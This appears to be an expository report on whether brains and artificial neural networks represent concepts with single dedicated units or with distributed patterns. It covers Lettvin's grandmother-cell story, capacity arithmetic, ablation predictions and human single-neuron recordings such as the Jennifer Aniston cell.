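# Grandmother cells and distributed codes: where neural networks keep concepts

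## What is a grandmother cell, and what did Lettvin's story claim?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one specific, complex thing, such as a person's own grandmother, however she appears. It is one answer to the old question of how brain cells, each of which can do little more than fire or stay quiet, represent a particular person, object or idea. The rival answer is that many cells each respond to something slightly different (wrinkles, white hair, several old women), and only the pattern across all of them represents her. Zimmer (2009) compares this to a football crowd forming a picture by holding up coloured squares, where a spectator may hold up the same colour for several pictures. Researchers now ask the same question about artificial neural networks, whose parts they can inspect one by one.

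### The surgeon and his patient

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that Jerry Lettvin, a neurophysiologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told his students. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) prints an abridged version of the surviving text, which comes from a letter Lettvin wrote to the vision scientist Horace Barlow in 1995. In the story, Akakhi Akakhievitch, a great but unknown neurosurgeon in the Urals, is convinced that specific cells contain specific ideas and sets out to find the ones for "mother". He finds about 18,000. They respond only to a mother, but in any form, whether living or stuffed, seen from the front or from behind, upside down, or in a photograph or caricature. He is writing up the discovery and thinking of the Nobel prize when Portnoy, the mother-ridden narrator of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, staggers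 in. Akakhievitch operates on him and removes all of his mother cells.

The central scene is the interview in the recovery room. Portnoy remembers his father but cannot answer when the surgeon asks whom his father married. He remembers a red dress that walked around the house with slippers under it, the blintzes on Thursday nights, and the screaming, but not who wore the dress, cooked or screamed. He still has the general idea of a mother and has lost only the idea of his own. Encouraged, Akakhievitch moves on to grandmother cells.

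The story is quite exact for a joke. Thousands of cells do the same job, so it doesn't require one cell per idea. Gross notes that with that much redundancy, losing one or two cells might make no difference, which is why the surgeon has to remove them all. The cells respond to the mother in whatever form she appears. The patient still remembers the dress and the blintzes after the operation, so those memories must be stored in other cells, which the mother cells had linked to a person.

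Lettvin's story is inconsistent about what the cells represent. They respond to *a* mother, yet removing them deletes the idea of one particular mother and spares the general idea. The same ambiguity carried over to the term "grandmother cell". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that scientists went on to use it both for a cell that responds to a person's own grandmother and for one that responds to any grandmother, often side by side. The psychologist Max Coltheart holds that a grandmother cell must respond to one individual, which excludes a cell for a class of things, however narrow the class.

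Gross gives two dates for the story, 1967 in the abstract and "around 1969" in the text. The later date is much more likely, because the patient in the story comes from Roth's novel, which appeared in 1969.

It is unclear whether Lettvin believed the story. Barwich has him telling it mockingly, while Zimmer presents it as a sudden inspiration that Lettvin thought plausible. He did have reason to take single cells seriously. In an autobiographical essay, Lettvin describes recording from a frog's optic nerve in the 1950s. One very thin fibre did not respond to a light switched on and off, which was then the standard test, but it became active whenever his colleague Humberto Maturana moved a hand towards the equipment. So a single cell could respond to something moving but not to light alone. Detecting movement is much simpler than recognising a mother, though, and the story itself is not evidence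 that any cell does that.

### The serious versions

Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed the idea seriously. In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), Konorski described "gnostic units", single neurons at the top of the visual system that each represent one whole percept, such as a face, a hand or a place. Gross traces the proposal to three bodies of work. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that neurons at successive stages of the cat's visual cortex respond to increasingly specific patterns, and that their responses depend less on where the pattern falls in the visual field. Konorski supposed that this progression continued at higher stages. Karl Pribram and Mortimer Mishkin had shown that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, become bad at telling objects apart by sight. Konorski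 also knew patients with agnosia, who see well enough but cannot recognise some class of things.

From this, Konorski predicted that gnostic units cluster in "gnostic fields", each for a category such as faces or places, and that destroying a field destroys recognition of its whole category. Gross, whose laboratory soon afterwards reported monkey neurons that fire in response to hands and faces, calls gnostic units virtually identical to grandmother cells. Barwich thinks the two ideas should be kept separate because they imply different processes. The predicted injuries look different: Portnoy loses the concept of one person, while Konorski's patient loses the ability to recognise faces in general. But part of that difference is only in how much tissue is destroyed.

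In 1890 William James imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in 1940 in favour of what he called a million-fold democracy of cells. In 1972 Barlow proposed something between the two. He thought one cell could not represent every aspect of a percept, but that a few cells could do so together. He called them "cardinal" cells because cardinals rank below the pope and are more numerous. The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces the five "dogmas" in which he set out the theory. According to the fourth, perception is the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as what a single word stands for. The fifth adds that faster firing in such a neuron corresponds to greater certainty that its pattern is present.

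Each of Barlow's cardinal cells contributes something different to a percept, whereas Lettvin's 18,000 cells are interchangeable copies. The two accounts are easy to confuse because both involve many cells. When the grandmother sits smiling at a window, for example, the active cardinal cells might include one for old women, one for smiles and one for windows, and the percept is their combination. One could still identify the meaning of each cardinal cell on its own, unlike that of a spectator in Zimmer's stadium.

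### How it became a foil

By the early 1970s the term "grandmother cell" had moved from laboratory jokes into journals. Barlow criticised the idea in 1972 without defining the term, and a year later the physiologist Colin Blakemore wrote of a "great debate" about it. Hubel and Wiesel, whose findings had made the idea conceivable, wrote in 1979 that they doubted such a cell existed but had no good alternative to offer. By the time of Gross's 2002 survey, grandmother cells appeared in nearly every introductory textbook on neuroscience or vision, often as a straw man before an explanation of how populations of cells represent objects.

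Bowers, a psychologist, is one of the few researchers who defend grandmother cells, and his version has them only for familiar things. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he complains that nobody ever proposed one neuron for every face, scene and thought a person could ever have, which would take more neurons than the brain has. David Plaut and James McClelland had objected that the brain cannot keep a neuron for one particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers replies that it needs one only if McClelland can tell that tulip from others; otherwise a cell for tulips in general will do. In his version, the cell can also respond weakly to similar things, as long as recognition happens only when its firing passes a threshold.

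If the brain needs cells only for familiar things, it may have enough to give each concept its own. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* estimates that a typical person remembers at most 10,000 concepts and that the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, has about a billion neurons. At Lettvin's 18,000 cells per concept, 10,000 concepts would take 180 million neurons, even if no two concepts shared any. Stephen Waydo, then a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, estimated that a concept activates at most about a million neurons in that region. If 10,000 concepts each activated a million neurons, the average neuron there would have to serve about ten of them. So whether a cell can belong to only one concept depends partly on how many cells each concept takes, and Waydo's estimate is only an upper bound.

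### Five claims under one name

Much of the argument since has been at cross purposes, because "grandmother cell" bundles together at least five claims:

1. *Selectivity*: the cell responds to one thing and not to others.
2. *Invariance*: it responds to that thing in whatever form it comes.
3. *Necessity*: take the cell or cells away and the concept is lost.
4. *Sufficiency*: activity in the cell or cells is enough to evoke the concept.
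5. *Number*: few cells, perhaps only one, represent each concept.

Any of these can be true where the others are false, including the first two, selectivity and invariance. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, mention monkey neurons that preferred the shape of a hand but responded much less when the hand pointed the wrong way, which is selectivity with limited invariance. A cell that fired at any human being, at any size and from any angle, would have invariance but little selectivity. It would respond to the grandmother every time but wouldn't help tell her from the neighbour. Selectivity is also hard to establish, because an experimenter can show only a limited number of pictures. A cell that fires at one picture out of a hundred might also have fired at others that weren't shown.

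Portnoy's operation could work only if the cells it removes are necessary for his concept of his mother. Thomas and French accept that grandmother cells may exist but doubt that they do anything. They imagine a machine that measures a customer's weight, blood sugar and so on, and passes the results through a network to four outputs, which serve pie, salad, noodles or steak. A fifth output, which learned in the same way as the others, lights a lamp: red for pie, green for salad, yellow for noodles, brown for steak. The lamp perfectly indicates which dish is coming, but unplugging it would not change what the customer is served.

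Thomas and French then describe three ways a brain might be wired. In the "dead-end" arrangement, a distributed population of cells drives both the grandmother cells and the cells that produce "Hi, Grandma", and the grandmother cells send signals to no other cells. In the "bottleneck" arrangement, nearly all the signals to speech pass through the grandmother cells, so losing a few of them would abolish recognition of Grandma but of nobody else. In the "integrated" arrangement, which Thomas and French think the most likely, the grandmother cells connect to the output, but the wider population already drives it fully, so removing them changes little or nothing. An electrode in a grandmother cell could record the same activity in all three arrangements.

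Their main evidence for doubting necessity is weaker than they suggest. It comes from recordings of 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that were sorting pictures into trees and non-trees. 83% of the time, a pattern-finding program could tell from the recordings which kind of picture the monkey had seen. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category made no significant difference to its accuracy, whereas leaving out 49 more broadly tuned neurons reduced it sharply. But the monkeys still had all these neurons when they sorted the pictures, so the result shows only what a program can extract from the recordings, and the monkey's brain may use something else. Also, none of the 57 responded to every picture in its preferred category, so they lacked the invariance that a grandmother cell is supposed to have.

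Thomas and French also cite a review of 79 cases of brain damage, which found people who had lost knowledge of whole classes of things, such as animals or fruit and vegetables, but nobody who had lost knowledge of just one familiar thing. This is evidence against a bottleneck of a few cells in one spot, but much weaker evidence against 18,000 cells scattered among others, because a stroke does not remove cells individually, as Akakhievitch did.

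A claim that a cell is necessary must also say which task it is necessary for. The researchers who found a neuron in one patient that fired at pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston argued in Scientific American that the patient did not need that cell to recognise her, but did need it to form new memories involving her. Parker and Newsome (1998) make the general point that a brain region's location and properties are clues to its role in perception, but the only direct approach is to examine what it contributes to a particular task. A cell can also be necessary without being selective. Cutting Portnoy's optic nerves would stop him recognising his mother by sight, but only because it would stop him seeing anything at all.

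Sufficiency hardly enters Lettvin's story, because the surgeon never switches a cell on. Writers also tend to confuse two meanings of the word. In the weaker sense, an onlooker can tell from the cell's activity that the grandmother is present, as the customer can tell from the lamp that there is pie. In the stronger sense, the one in the list, making the cell fire would bring her to mind. The lamp is not sufficient in this sense, because lighting it by hand produces no pie. A cell can be sufficient without being necessary, as when any one of a thousand identical cells can evoke the concept by itself. A cell that has an effect only when a partner fires too may be necessary but is not sufficient.

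The number of cells is independent of the rest. One cell could be selective but useless, like the lamp, and a population of millions could be indispensable. But the number does affect how an experiment has to test necessity. If there are thousands of copies, removing a single cell and seeing no effect provides almost no evidence about whether the group is necessary.

### The same question in an artificial network

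In Lettvin's story, Akakhievitch finds every cell of one kind in a living brain and removes them all without touching their neighbours. No real surgeon could do this, but the equivalent operation on an artificial neural network takes a few lines of code.

Such a network consists of *units*, also called artificial neurons, in a series of *layers*. Each unit takes in numbers, usually from the layer before, and puts out one number, its *activation*. To get it, the unit multiplies each incoming number x by a *weight* w, which sets how much that input counts and in which direction, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

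a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a unit is either inactive or active to some degree. Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error.

Two kinds of network matter most in the rest of this report. An *image classifier* takes in the pixels of a picture and chooses a label from a fixed list of *output classes*, such as tabby cat or school bus. Many classifiers are *convolutional*, which means they apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A "unit" in such a network is one filter, which produces an activation for each position. A *language model* takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment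 that might come next.

Engineers give each output class its own unit in a classifier's last layer, just as the food machine has one output for pie, so the dispute doesn't arise there. If the tabby-cat unit is deleted, the network can no longer output "tabby cat", and if the unit's activation is pushed high enough, the network outputs "tabby cat" even for a picture of a bus. The unit is necessary and sufficient for that output by design, but it need not be selective, since other striped cats will usually excite it to some extent. A language model's last layer likewise has one output per word or fragment, but a fragment of text is not a concept, and "Nan", "my father's mother" and "Grandma" may all refer to the same woman. In the layers before the last, nobody assigns anything to any unit. Training might give tabby cats or grandmothers their own units there, or it might spread them over hundreds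 of units that also serve for other things, and the only way to find out is to examine the trained network.

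## What do local and distributed codes predict about a network?

A *code* maps the items that a layer of a network represents to the activations of its units. In a *local* (or localist) code, each unit stands for one item, such as a word or a face. In a *distributed* code, each item is a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) drew this distinction for *parallel distributed processing* (PDP), a school of psychology that models memory, reading and perception with networks of simple units. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) describes PDP models as the precursors of today's deep networks, which engineers mostly train with the same algorithm.

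A local code can have several units per item. Lettvin's 18,000 mother cells would form a local code, because each of them represents only the mother. A grandmother cell belongs to a local code whose items are as complex as people, but a local code can also represent simpler items such as letters or colours.

*A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) quotes a practical test that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe proposed in 1995. In a local code, "activity in individual units can be interpreted directly", whereas in a distributed code an observer must also know what other units are doing. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) gives the example of a computer keyboard, which is a local code for letters. Leaving aside Shift and Control, pressing the Q key means Q, whatever happens to the other keys. Inside the computer, the same letter becomes a string of ones and zeros, and any one of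 those digits leaves many letters possible.

Distributed codes vary in how many units are on at once. In a *dense* code, about half the units are on, while in a *sparse* code only a small share are. Finding one unit on doesn't identify the item in either code, but it rules out more items in a sparse code. If each item turns on 5% of the units, finding a particular unit on rules out about 95% of the items, compared with about half in a dense code.

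The result of Thorpe's test depends on what the observer wants to read. McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of word recognition has a layer of units for letters in each position and, above it, a layer of units for words. The word "time" switches on four letter units, each of which is also used for other words. Roy counts the letter units as local because "t in first position" makes sense by itself. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, call the same layer local relative to letters and distributed relative to words. Their wording is more useful because anyone who uses it must say which items a code is local to. By Roy's standard, any unit with an interpretable response is local, including an edge detector, which was never at issue in the argument over grandmother cells.

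A network with a distributed code can also have specialised regions. Hinton and colleagues expect separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with a distributed code inside each. So Konorski's gnostic fields could exist without containing any gnostic units.

### Concepts that match no unit

Even where no unit passes Thorpe's test, a single number may still track a concept, if that number combines the activations of several units. Imagine a layer of two units that receives holiday photographs. A photograph shows the grandmother to some degree g and the sea to some degree s, and the activations are

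a₁ = 2g + s

a₂ = g + 2s

An activation of 2 in the first unit could come from the grandmother alone (g = 1, s = 0) or from the sea alone (g = 0, s = 2). But the two units' activations together determine both values: g = (2a₁ − a₂)/3 and s = (2a₂ − a₁)/3.

A weighted combination like this is a *direction*, because the weights define an arrow on a graph with one axis for each unit. A single unit is also a direction. Its weight is one and all the others are zero, so the arrow runs along that unit's *axis*. The grandmother's direction runs along neither axis.

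Producing a concept requires different weights from reading it. To make the layer behave as if the grandmother had appeared, an experimenter would add 2 to the first unit and 1 to the second, even though the second unit has a negative weight in the formula for g.

Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, think trained networks usually represent meaningful features as directions in a layer's activity. They cite a network of Hinton's that learned who was related to whom in two families. In some training runs, single units came to represent nationality, generation, gender or branch of the family. More generally, Plaut and McClelland say, such features correspond to principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most.

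### How many items can 100 units represent?

Suppose a layer has 100 units that are each either on or off.

- If each item has its own unit, the layer can represent 100 items.
- If exactly five units are on for each item, the number of items is the number of ways to choose five units from 100: (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520.
- If any pattern may stand for an item, there are two possibilities for each unit, so 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

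A distributed code can represent more items than a local code mostly because its items share units. With 100 units, a local code that gives each item five units of its own can represent only 20 items. Sharing raises the limit to about 75 million items, still with five units on per item, and each unit then takes part in 3,764,376 of them.

This arithmetic is the traditional argument that grandmother cells would need far too many neurons. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin accept it for the layer that takes in a stimulus, which must be able to represent anything that might appear, but reject it for memory. 2¹⁰⁰ is the number of patterns a layer could show, but a network stores memories in its connections, which can hold far fewer.

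A memory for 5,000 items with 10,000 bits of information about each, such as a person's face, name and history, must hold 50 million bits. Each neuron is estimated to have about 10,000 connections that store about one usable bit each, so the memory needs about 5,000 neurons. That is enough to give each item its own neuron, so sharing neurons between items saves none. Sharing does save neurons when there is much less to remember about each item.

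Two published memory designs show how local and distributed codes can differ in capacity. In both, each memory is a set of 50 facts about a person. John Hopfield's design is fully distributed, with 1,000 neurons and nearly a million connections, and its performance deteriorates at around 250 memories. A design by Baum, Moody and Wilczek adds one neuron for each memory, and would hold 500 with the same number of connections and 50% more neurons. But these added neurons work only because a distributed layer feeds them, so the comparison doesn't support using local codes throughout a network. In *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, Thorpe also raises the possibility that highly distributed and highly local codes coexist in the same parts of the brain.

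### What the count leaves out

Counting the patterns a code can produce doesn't show whether similar things get similar patterns, which a network needs in order to generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In the distributed scheme of Hinton and colleagues, learning changes the connections from all the units active for chimpanzees. Gorillas share many of those units, so the network also somewhat predicts that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, the connections from the units common to all apes weaken again, and the association with onions remains in the connections from the units that set chimpanzees apart. In a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect predictions about gorillas unless some extra mechanism spreads activity from one unit to its neighbours. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008)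 points out that a distributed code with randomly chosen patterns would be no better, because similar animals might get quite different patterns.

Local and distributed codes also differ in how easily later layers can use them. A later unit adds up weighted activations, and this isn't always enough. Hinton and colleagues consider three-letter strings made of w or l, then i or e, then g or f, of which only "wig" and "leg" are words. Give each letter in each position its own unit, and let an output unit switch on when the total passes a threshold. If "wig" and "leg" both pass, their totals add up to more than twice the threshold. The non-words "weg" and "lig" contain the same letters between them, so their totals add up to the same amount, and at least one of them passes too. No direction in that layer separates words from non-words, even though the letters fully determine which strings are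 words. Adding units for the pairs "wi" and "le" solves the problem without needing one unit per word. Földiák notes that sparse codes run into this problem less often than dense ones, and local codes never do.

Codes also differ in how many items they can represent at once. Suppose the grandmother and a bus each switch on five different units out of 100. The ten active units contain 252 sets of five, so if the code uses every possible pattern, 250 absent items also have all their units active and can't be told apart from the two real ones. Földiák calls these "ghost" items. If the code uses only 1,000 patterns, picked at random, a ghost appears in about one pair in 300. A sparse code can therefore represent a few items at once only if it leaves most of its possible patterns unused. A dense code can represent only one item at a time, while a local code can represent any number. Bowers thinks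 this ambiguity, called the "superposition catastrophe", pushes some networks towards local codes during training.

A unit that responds to many things may still contribute to a very precise representation. Hinton and colleagues consider the position of a dot on a plane. If 10,000 units each cover their own small square, the layer can tell apart 100 positions along each side. If each unit instead covers a large circle that overlaps with others, a unit switches on or off whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle, so precision depends on how many edges the dot crosses. For a feature with k properties, precision is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the region each one covers. With six properties, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as precise. This advantage lasts only while few things are present, because otherwise several fall inside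 the same region.

Distributed codes are also said to survive damage well. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 strings of letters to meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which served many words. The intact network was right 99.9% of the time. With one intermediate unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, typically spread over several words, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. A local code could have used the same 20 units, one for each word. Removing a unit would then have deleted one word, causing 500 errors in 10,000 tests if all words came up equally often. But extra copies of its units can protect a local code. Földiák calculates that if a unit works 99% of the time, at least one of two independent copies will work 99.99% of the time.

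### Predictions

In pure form, the codes lead to these expectations:

| | Local code | Sparse distributed code | Dense distributed code | Direction along no unit's axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording from one unit | Strongest response to one item, weaker responses to similar ones | On for a few items, related or not | On for about half of all items | Rises with the concept, but with other features too |
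| Ablating one unit (fixing its activation, usually at zero) | One item is lost, or nothing if the unit has copies | Slight damage to the few items that share the unit | Very slight damage to many items | Small error in the reading of several concepts |
| Activating one unit | Evokes its item, if later layers use the unit | Weak push towards every item that shares the unit | No recognisable effect | Small push along several concepts at once |
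| Reading a random subset of units | Identifies items whose own units are in the subset, with hints about similar ones | Narrows the choice, more so if several active units are in the subset | Accuracy rises with each added unit | A rough estimate that improves with more units |
| Rotating the axes | Units lose their selectivity | Patterns become denser | Little change | Equally readable, with new weights |
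| Learning a new item | Takes an unused unit and leaves other items alone | Disturbs the few items whose patterns overlap | Disturbs many items | Disturbs concepts whose directions overlap |

Rotating the axes means replacing the activations with the same number of mixtures of them, without losing information. Foldiak and Endres note that anything that can be read out from the original activations with a weighted sum can also be read out from the mixtures with another weighted sum, although the sparseness of the code may change greatly. The units could still be special, because the function f acts on each unit's total separately. Comparing them with random mixtures is a useful test. If a layer's units are no more selective than the mixtures, there is no reason to treat the units as special.

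Both local and distributed codes have trouble adding new items. If learning can only strengthen or weaken existing connections, a local code needs a spare unit that already has the right ones. Hinton and colleagues calculate that among a million units with 10,000 random connections each, the chance that any unit is connected to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. A distributed code doesn't need such a unit, since slight changes to many connections can create a new pattern. But changing shared connections can also damage old knowledge, and Földiák says that a dense code usually cannot take on new associations unless the network retrains on everything it has learned. A network with a local code may learn a new association from a single example.

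### What Bowers and his critics disagree about

Bowers allows grandmother cells to respond weakly to things similar to what they stand for. Units in McClelland and Rumelhart's model do the same. The input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and weakly activates the unit for "blue", which still stands for "blue".

Plaut and McClelland accept that this happens, but they object that Bowers conflates which units are active when an item appears with where the network keeps its knowledge of that item. In the same model, the connections of a single unit hold the knowledge that "time" is a word. If that unit is deleted, the model no longer treats "time" as a word, although the units for its four letters respond exactly as before. Bowers's claim makes sense as a claim about knowledge, but his evidence for it was recordings of activity. The objection is a good one, and it suggests that he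 would need evidence of what stops working when particular units are removed.

Plaut and McClelland also deny that selective units count against PDP. Bowers had taken the theory to predict dense patterns in which each unit responds to unrelated things. Plaut and McClelland separate *sparsity*, the share of units that an item activates, from *perplexity*, how unrelated the things that activate one unit are. A unit could respond to very few unrelated things, or to many similar ones. They say PDP theory leaves both quantities to be determined by training. This position is consistent, but it means that no degree of selectivity could refute PDP. Bowers reports that PDP models and deep networks often learn local codes, and he presents this as a failure of the theory. Plaut and McClelland, who had written in 2000 that training can discover "localist-like" codes, see this as something the theory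 allows.

Their most serious objection concerns which things get units. Besides the tulip, they mention the piece of toast that Bowers ate on 28 February 2009. He had never seen it before, so he must have recognised it through experience with other toast. A single unit for toast in general would be enough for that, but toast varies in its bread, browning and toppings, and some of these differences matter to the person eating it. However many units the localist adds for kinds of toast, there will be further differences that the units cannot express. The localist could instead give every piece of toast ever eaten its own unit and let all of them contribute to recognising the next one, but then the knowledge lies in many units together, which is a distributed code. In their earlier paper, Plaut and McClelland raise the same difficulty about spelling when they ask whether a reader who comes across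 "ANTARTICA" needs a new unit for the misspelling.

In the reply where he settles for a general tulip unit, Bowers adds that the vividness of a particular tulip might come from the specific set of cells active at all levels of the visual system. This concedes a good deal, because a distributed pattern would then make one tulip look different from the next, and the local code would cover only the identification of familiar kinds and individuals. The remaining claim is definite only once someone has specified which kinds and individuals the local code covers.

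An image classifier's output classes provide a list of concepts to test for, but the layers before the last may not have units for those concepts. A layer might have no unit for tabby cats but have one for stripes and another for pointed ears. An experimenter who tested only the output classes would call that layer's code distributed, even though it is local with respect to features like stripes and pointed ears.

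### Which observations can separate the two positions?

Mike Page, another defender of local codes, has tried to make the claim exact. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) defines a model as local for a type of item if every familiar item of that type has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. This condition alone is too easy to meet, because every unit responds most strongly to something. If 1,000 units responded to 110 faces at random, there would be about a 99% chance that every face had at least one unit that responded most strongly to it. Page's definition is stricter because it also requires the maximal response to serve as a signal that the item is present, and recordings alone cannot establish that it does.

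Recordings that use few stimuli can make a distributed code look local. In the code with five of 100 units on, each unit responds to 5% of all items. With 20 randomly chosen pictures, 59% of the units that respond at all respond to exactly one. With 100 pictures, the figure falls to 3%. Collins and Jin make the same point about Hopfield's fully distributed memory, where many neurons would seem to fire for only one person if the experimenter used fewer than about 10 or 20 stimuli.

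Recordings can also make a local code look distributed. Page built a network with one unit for each of 110 pictures of faces. Each unit responded more strongly the more similar a picture was to its own, and the network identified all 110 correctly. He then tried to work out which face was present from the responses of up to 14 units, always leaving out the unit for that face. The number of faces he could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of units. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee had found the same growth in monkeys and taken it as proof of a "truly distributed" code. In Page's network, the other units were informative because they responded in proportion to similarity, as Bowers says local units may. The network also scored 0.85 on a sparseness index where Rolls and Treves read anything above about 0.60 as a very distributed code.

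Better evidence would come from changing an item gradually. In Page's favourite example, monkeys learned pairs of patterns and the researchers then distorted the patterns step by step. A unit that stands for a learned pattern should respond more to that pattern than to any distortion of it. Collins and Jin suggest checking whether the things that activate a unit have something in common. A cell that responds to an actress and to a restaurant might stand for the evening when the patient saw her there, which would still make it local. An experimenter who looks for a connection afterwards can find one for almost any unit, so a connection counts as evidence only if it correctly predicts what else will activate the unit.

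Ablation tests where a network keeps its knowledge, which is the test Plaut and McClelland found missing. A local code may have several copies of a unit, so the experimenter has to remove every unit that responds strongly to an item, then check both that item and the others. The removal should leave the other items intact in a local code but impair many of them in a dense one. Sparse codes are harder to tell from local ones. In the code with five units on out of 100, removing all five of the grandmother's units would erase her completely, but out of 1,000 other items with random patterns, about 770 would lose nothing, 211 would lose one of their five units, and only 19 would lose two or more. Page considers "semi-localist" as meaningless a term as "semi-pregnant", while Spratling and Johnson (2004) argue in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* that local and distributed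 codes use the same mechanism and are not opposites.

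## What have recordings from brains shown?

Researchers record from a single neuron by placing a very thin wire beside it and counting its electrical pulses, called spikes. A neuron responds to a picture if it fires clearly more spikes after the picture appears than before. Most evidence about grandmother cells in brains comes from such counts, mainly in monkeys and people with epilepsy.

### Face cells in monkeys

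Around 1970, Gross and his colleagues at MIT found neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that responded selectively to hands or faces. In *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, he says they were probably watching for such cells because they knew of Konorski's prediction. Other laboratories began to confirm the finding about ten years later, and for some time face cells were the strongest evidence for grandmother cells.

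Most face cells fail the strict definition of a grandmother cell, because even the most selective usually also fire, more weakly, at a variety of other faces. Different cells also respond to different aspects of a face, which suggests to Gross that groups of cells represent each face together. He thinks face cells are much easier to find than, say, banana cells because monkeys have more need to tell faces apart, and faces are unusually similar to one another, so the brain devotes a specialised population of cells to them.

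Bowers's version of the theory allows weak responses to other faces, so such responses don't refute it. The most promising monkey cell for his version comes from Young and Yamane, who recorded from 850 neurons in the temporal cortex while showing 27 faces. One neuron responded strongly to one face, weakly to another and to none of the rest. Plaut and McClelland object that the cell may have responded to some part of the face that was distinctive only among those 27. They also ask what the other 849 neurons were doing. A localist can answer that they stand for faces that weren't in the set, but then the selective cell might also have responded to some of those missing faces.

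Other recordings from the same part of the brain seem to show much broader responses. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, tested macaque face cells with 23 pictures of faces and 45 of other scenes, and reported an average sparseness of about 33%. Their index is the square of a cell's average response divided by the average of its squared responses, so 33% doesn't mean that each cell responds to a third of the pictures. A cell that fires 50 spikes at one picture and 5 at each of 99 others scores 0.60, the same as a cell that fires equally at 60 pictures and is silent for the other 40. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, therefore think that high values can be completely misleading about the code, since they may mostly reflect how much a cell's many low responses vary.

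The best evidence for a local code in an animal comes from zebra finches. Hahnloser, Kozhevnikov and Fee found neurons that each fire at only one moment of the bird's own song. The song is much simpler than a face, and an experimenter can record all of it and check every moment, whereas nobody can show a monkey every face or test a person on everything they know.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

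When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes for a week or more to find out where the seizures start. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. The electrodes were in four parts of the medial temporal lobe: the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal gyrus.

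Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second. Later, usually on the same day, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each thing that had triggered a response. They obtained 993 recordings in these later sessions, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small clusters of neurons whose spikes they couldn't separate. They counted a response only if it exceeded the average activity before the picture by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes. Of the recordings, 132 showed a response to at least one picture, and on average to only 2.8% of the pictures.

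The most famous neuron was in one patient's left hippocampus. The patient saw 87 pictures, including seven of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. The neuron fired about five spikes for each of those seven and was otherwise almost silent. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt.

To measure invariance, the researchers tested how well a threshold on the number of spikes could separate pictures of one person from all the other pictures. A score of 1 meant that some threshold separated them perfectly, and a score of about 0.5 meant that the cell did no better than chance. The neuron that responded to Aniston scored 1.00. The researchers repeated the calculation with 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures and called a response invariant only if the real group scored higher than all 99. Of the 132 responsive recordings, 51 passed. Of these, 38 responded to particular people, six to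 landmarks, five to animals and two to foods. But eight of the 51 responded to two different people, or to a person and an object.

Some cells also responded to names. A neuron in another patient fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not at other people dressed as Catwoman. Eight of the 132 responded to both a person or thing and its written name, and to no other name. One cluster responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient thought both buildings were the Sydney Opera House. The cluster also fired at the words "Sydney Opera", so its response seems to have depended on what the patient thought the pictures showed.

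Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, collects later examples from the same researchers, including a neuron that fired in response to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written or spoken name. It also responded, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Roy cites an estimate that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe are of this kind. In the 2005 recordings, such cells made up about 40% of those that responded to anything, but 5% of all 993 cells recorded.

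These cells depend less than face cells do on what a picture looks like. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) contrast their responses with the graded ones common in visual cortex. They argue that neurons in the medial temporal lobe mostly do not represent sensory features, and that a full memory combines the activity of these neurons with that of cells elsewhere in the cortex that do.

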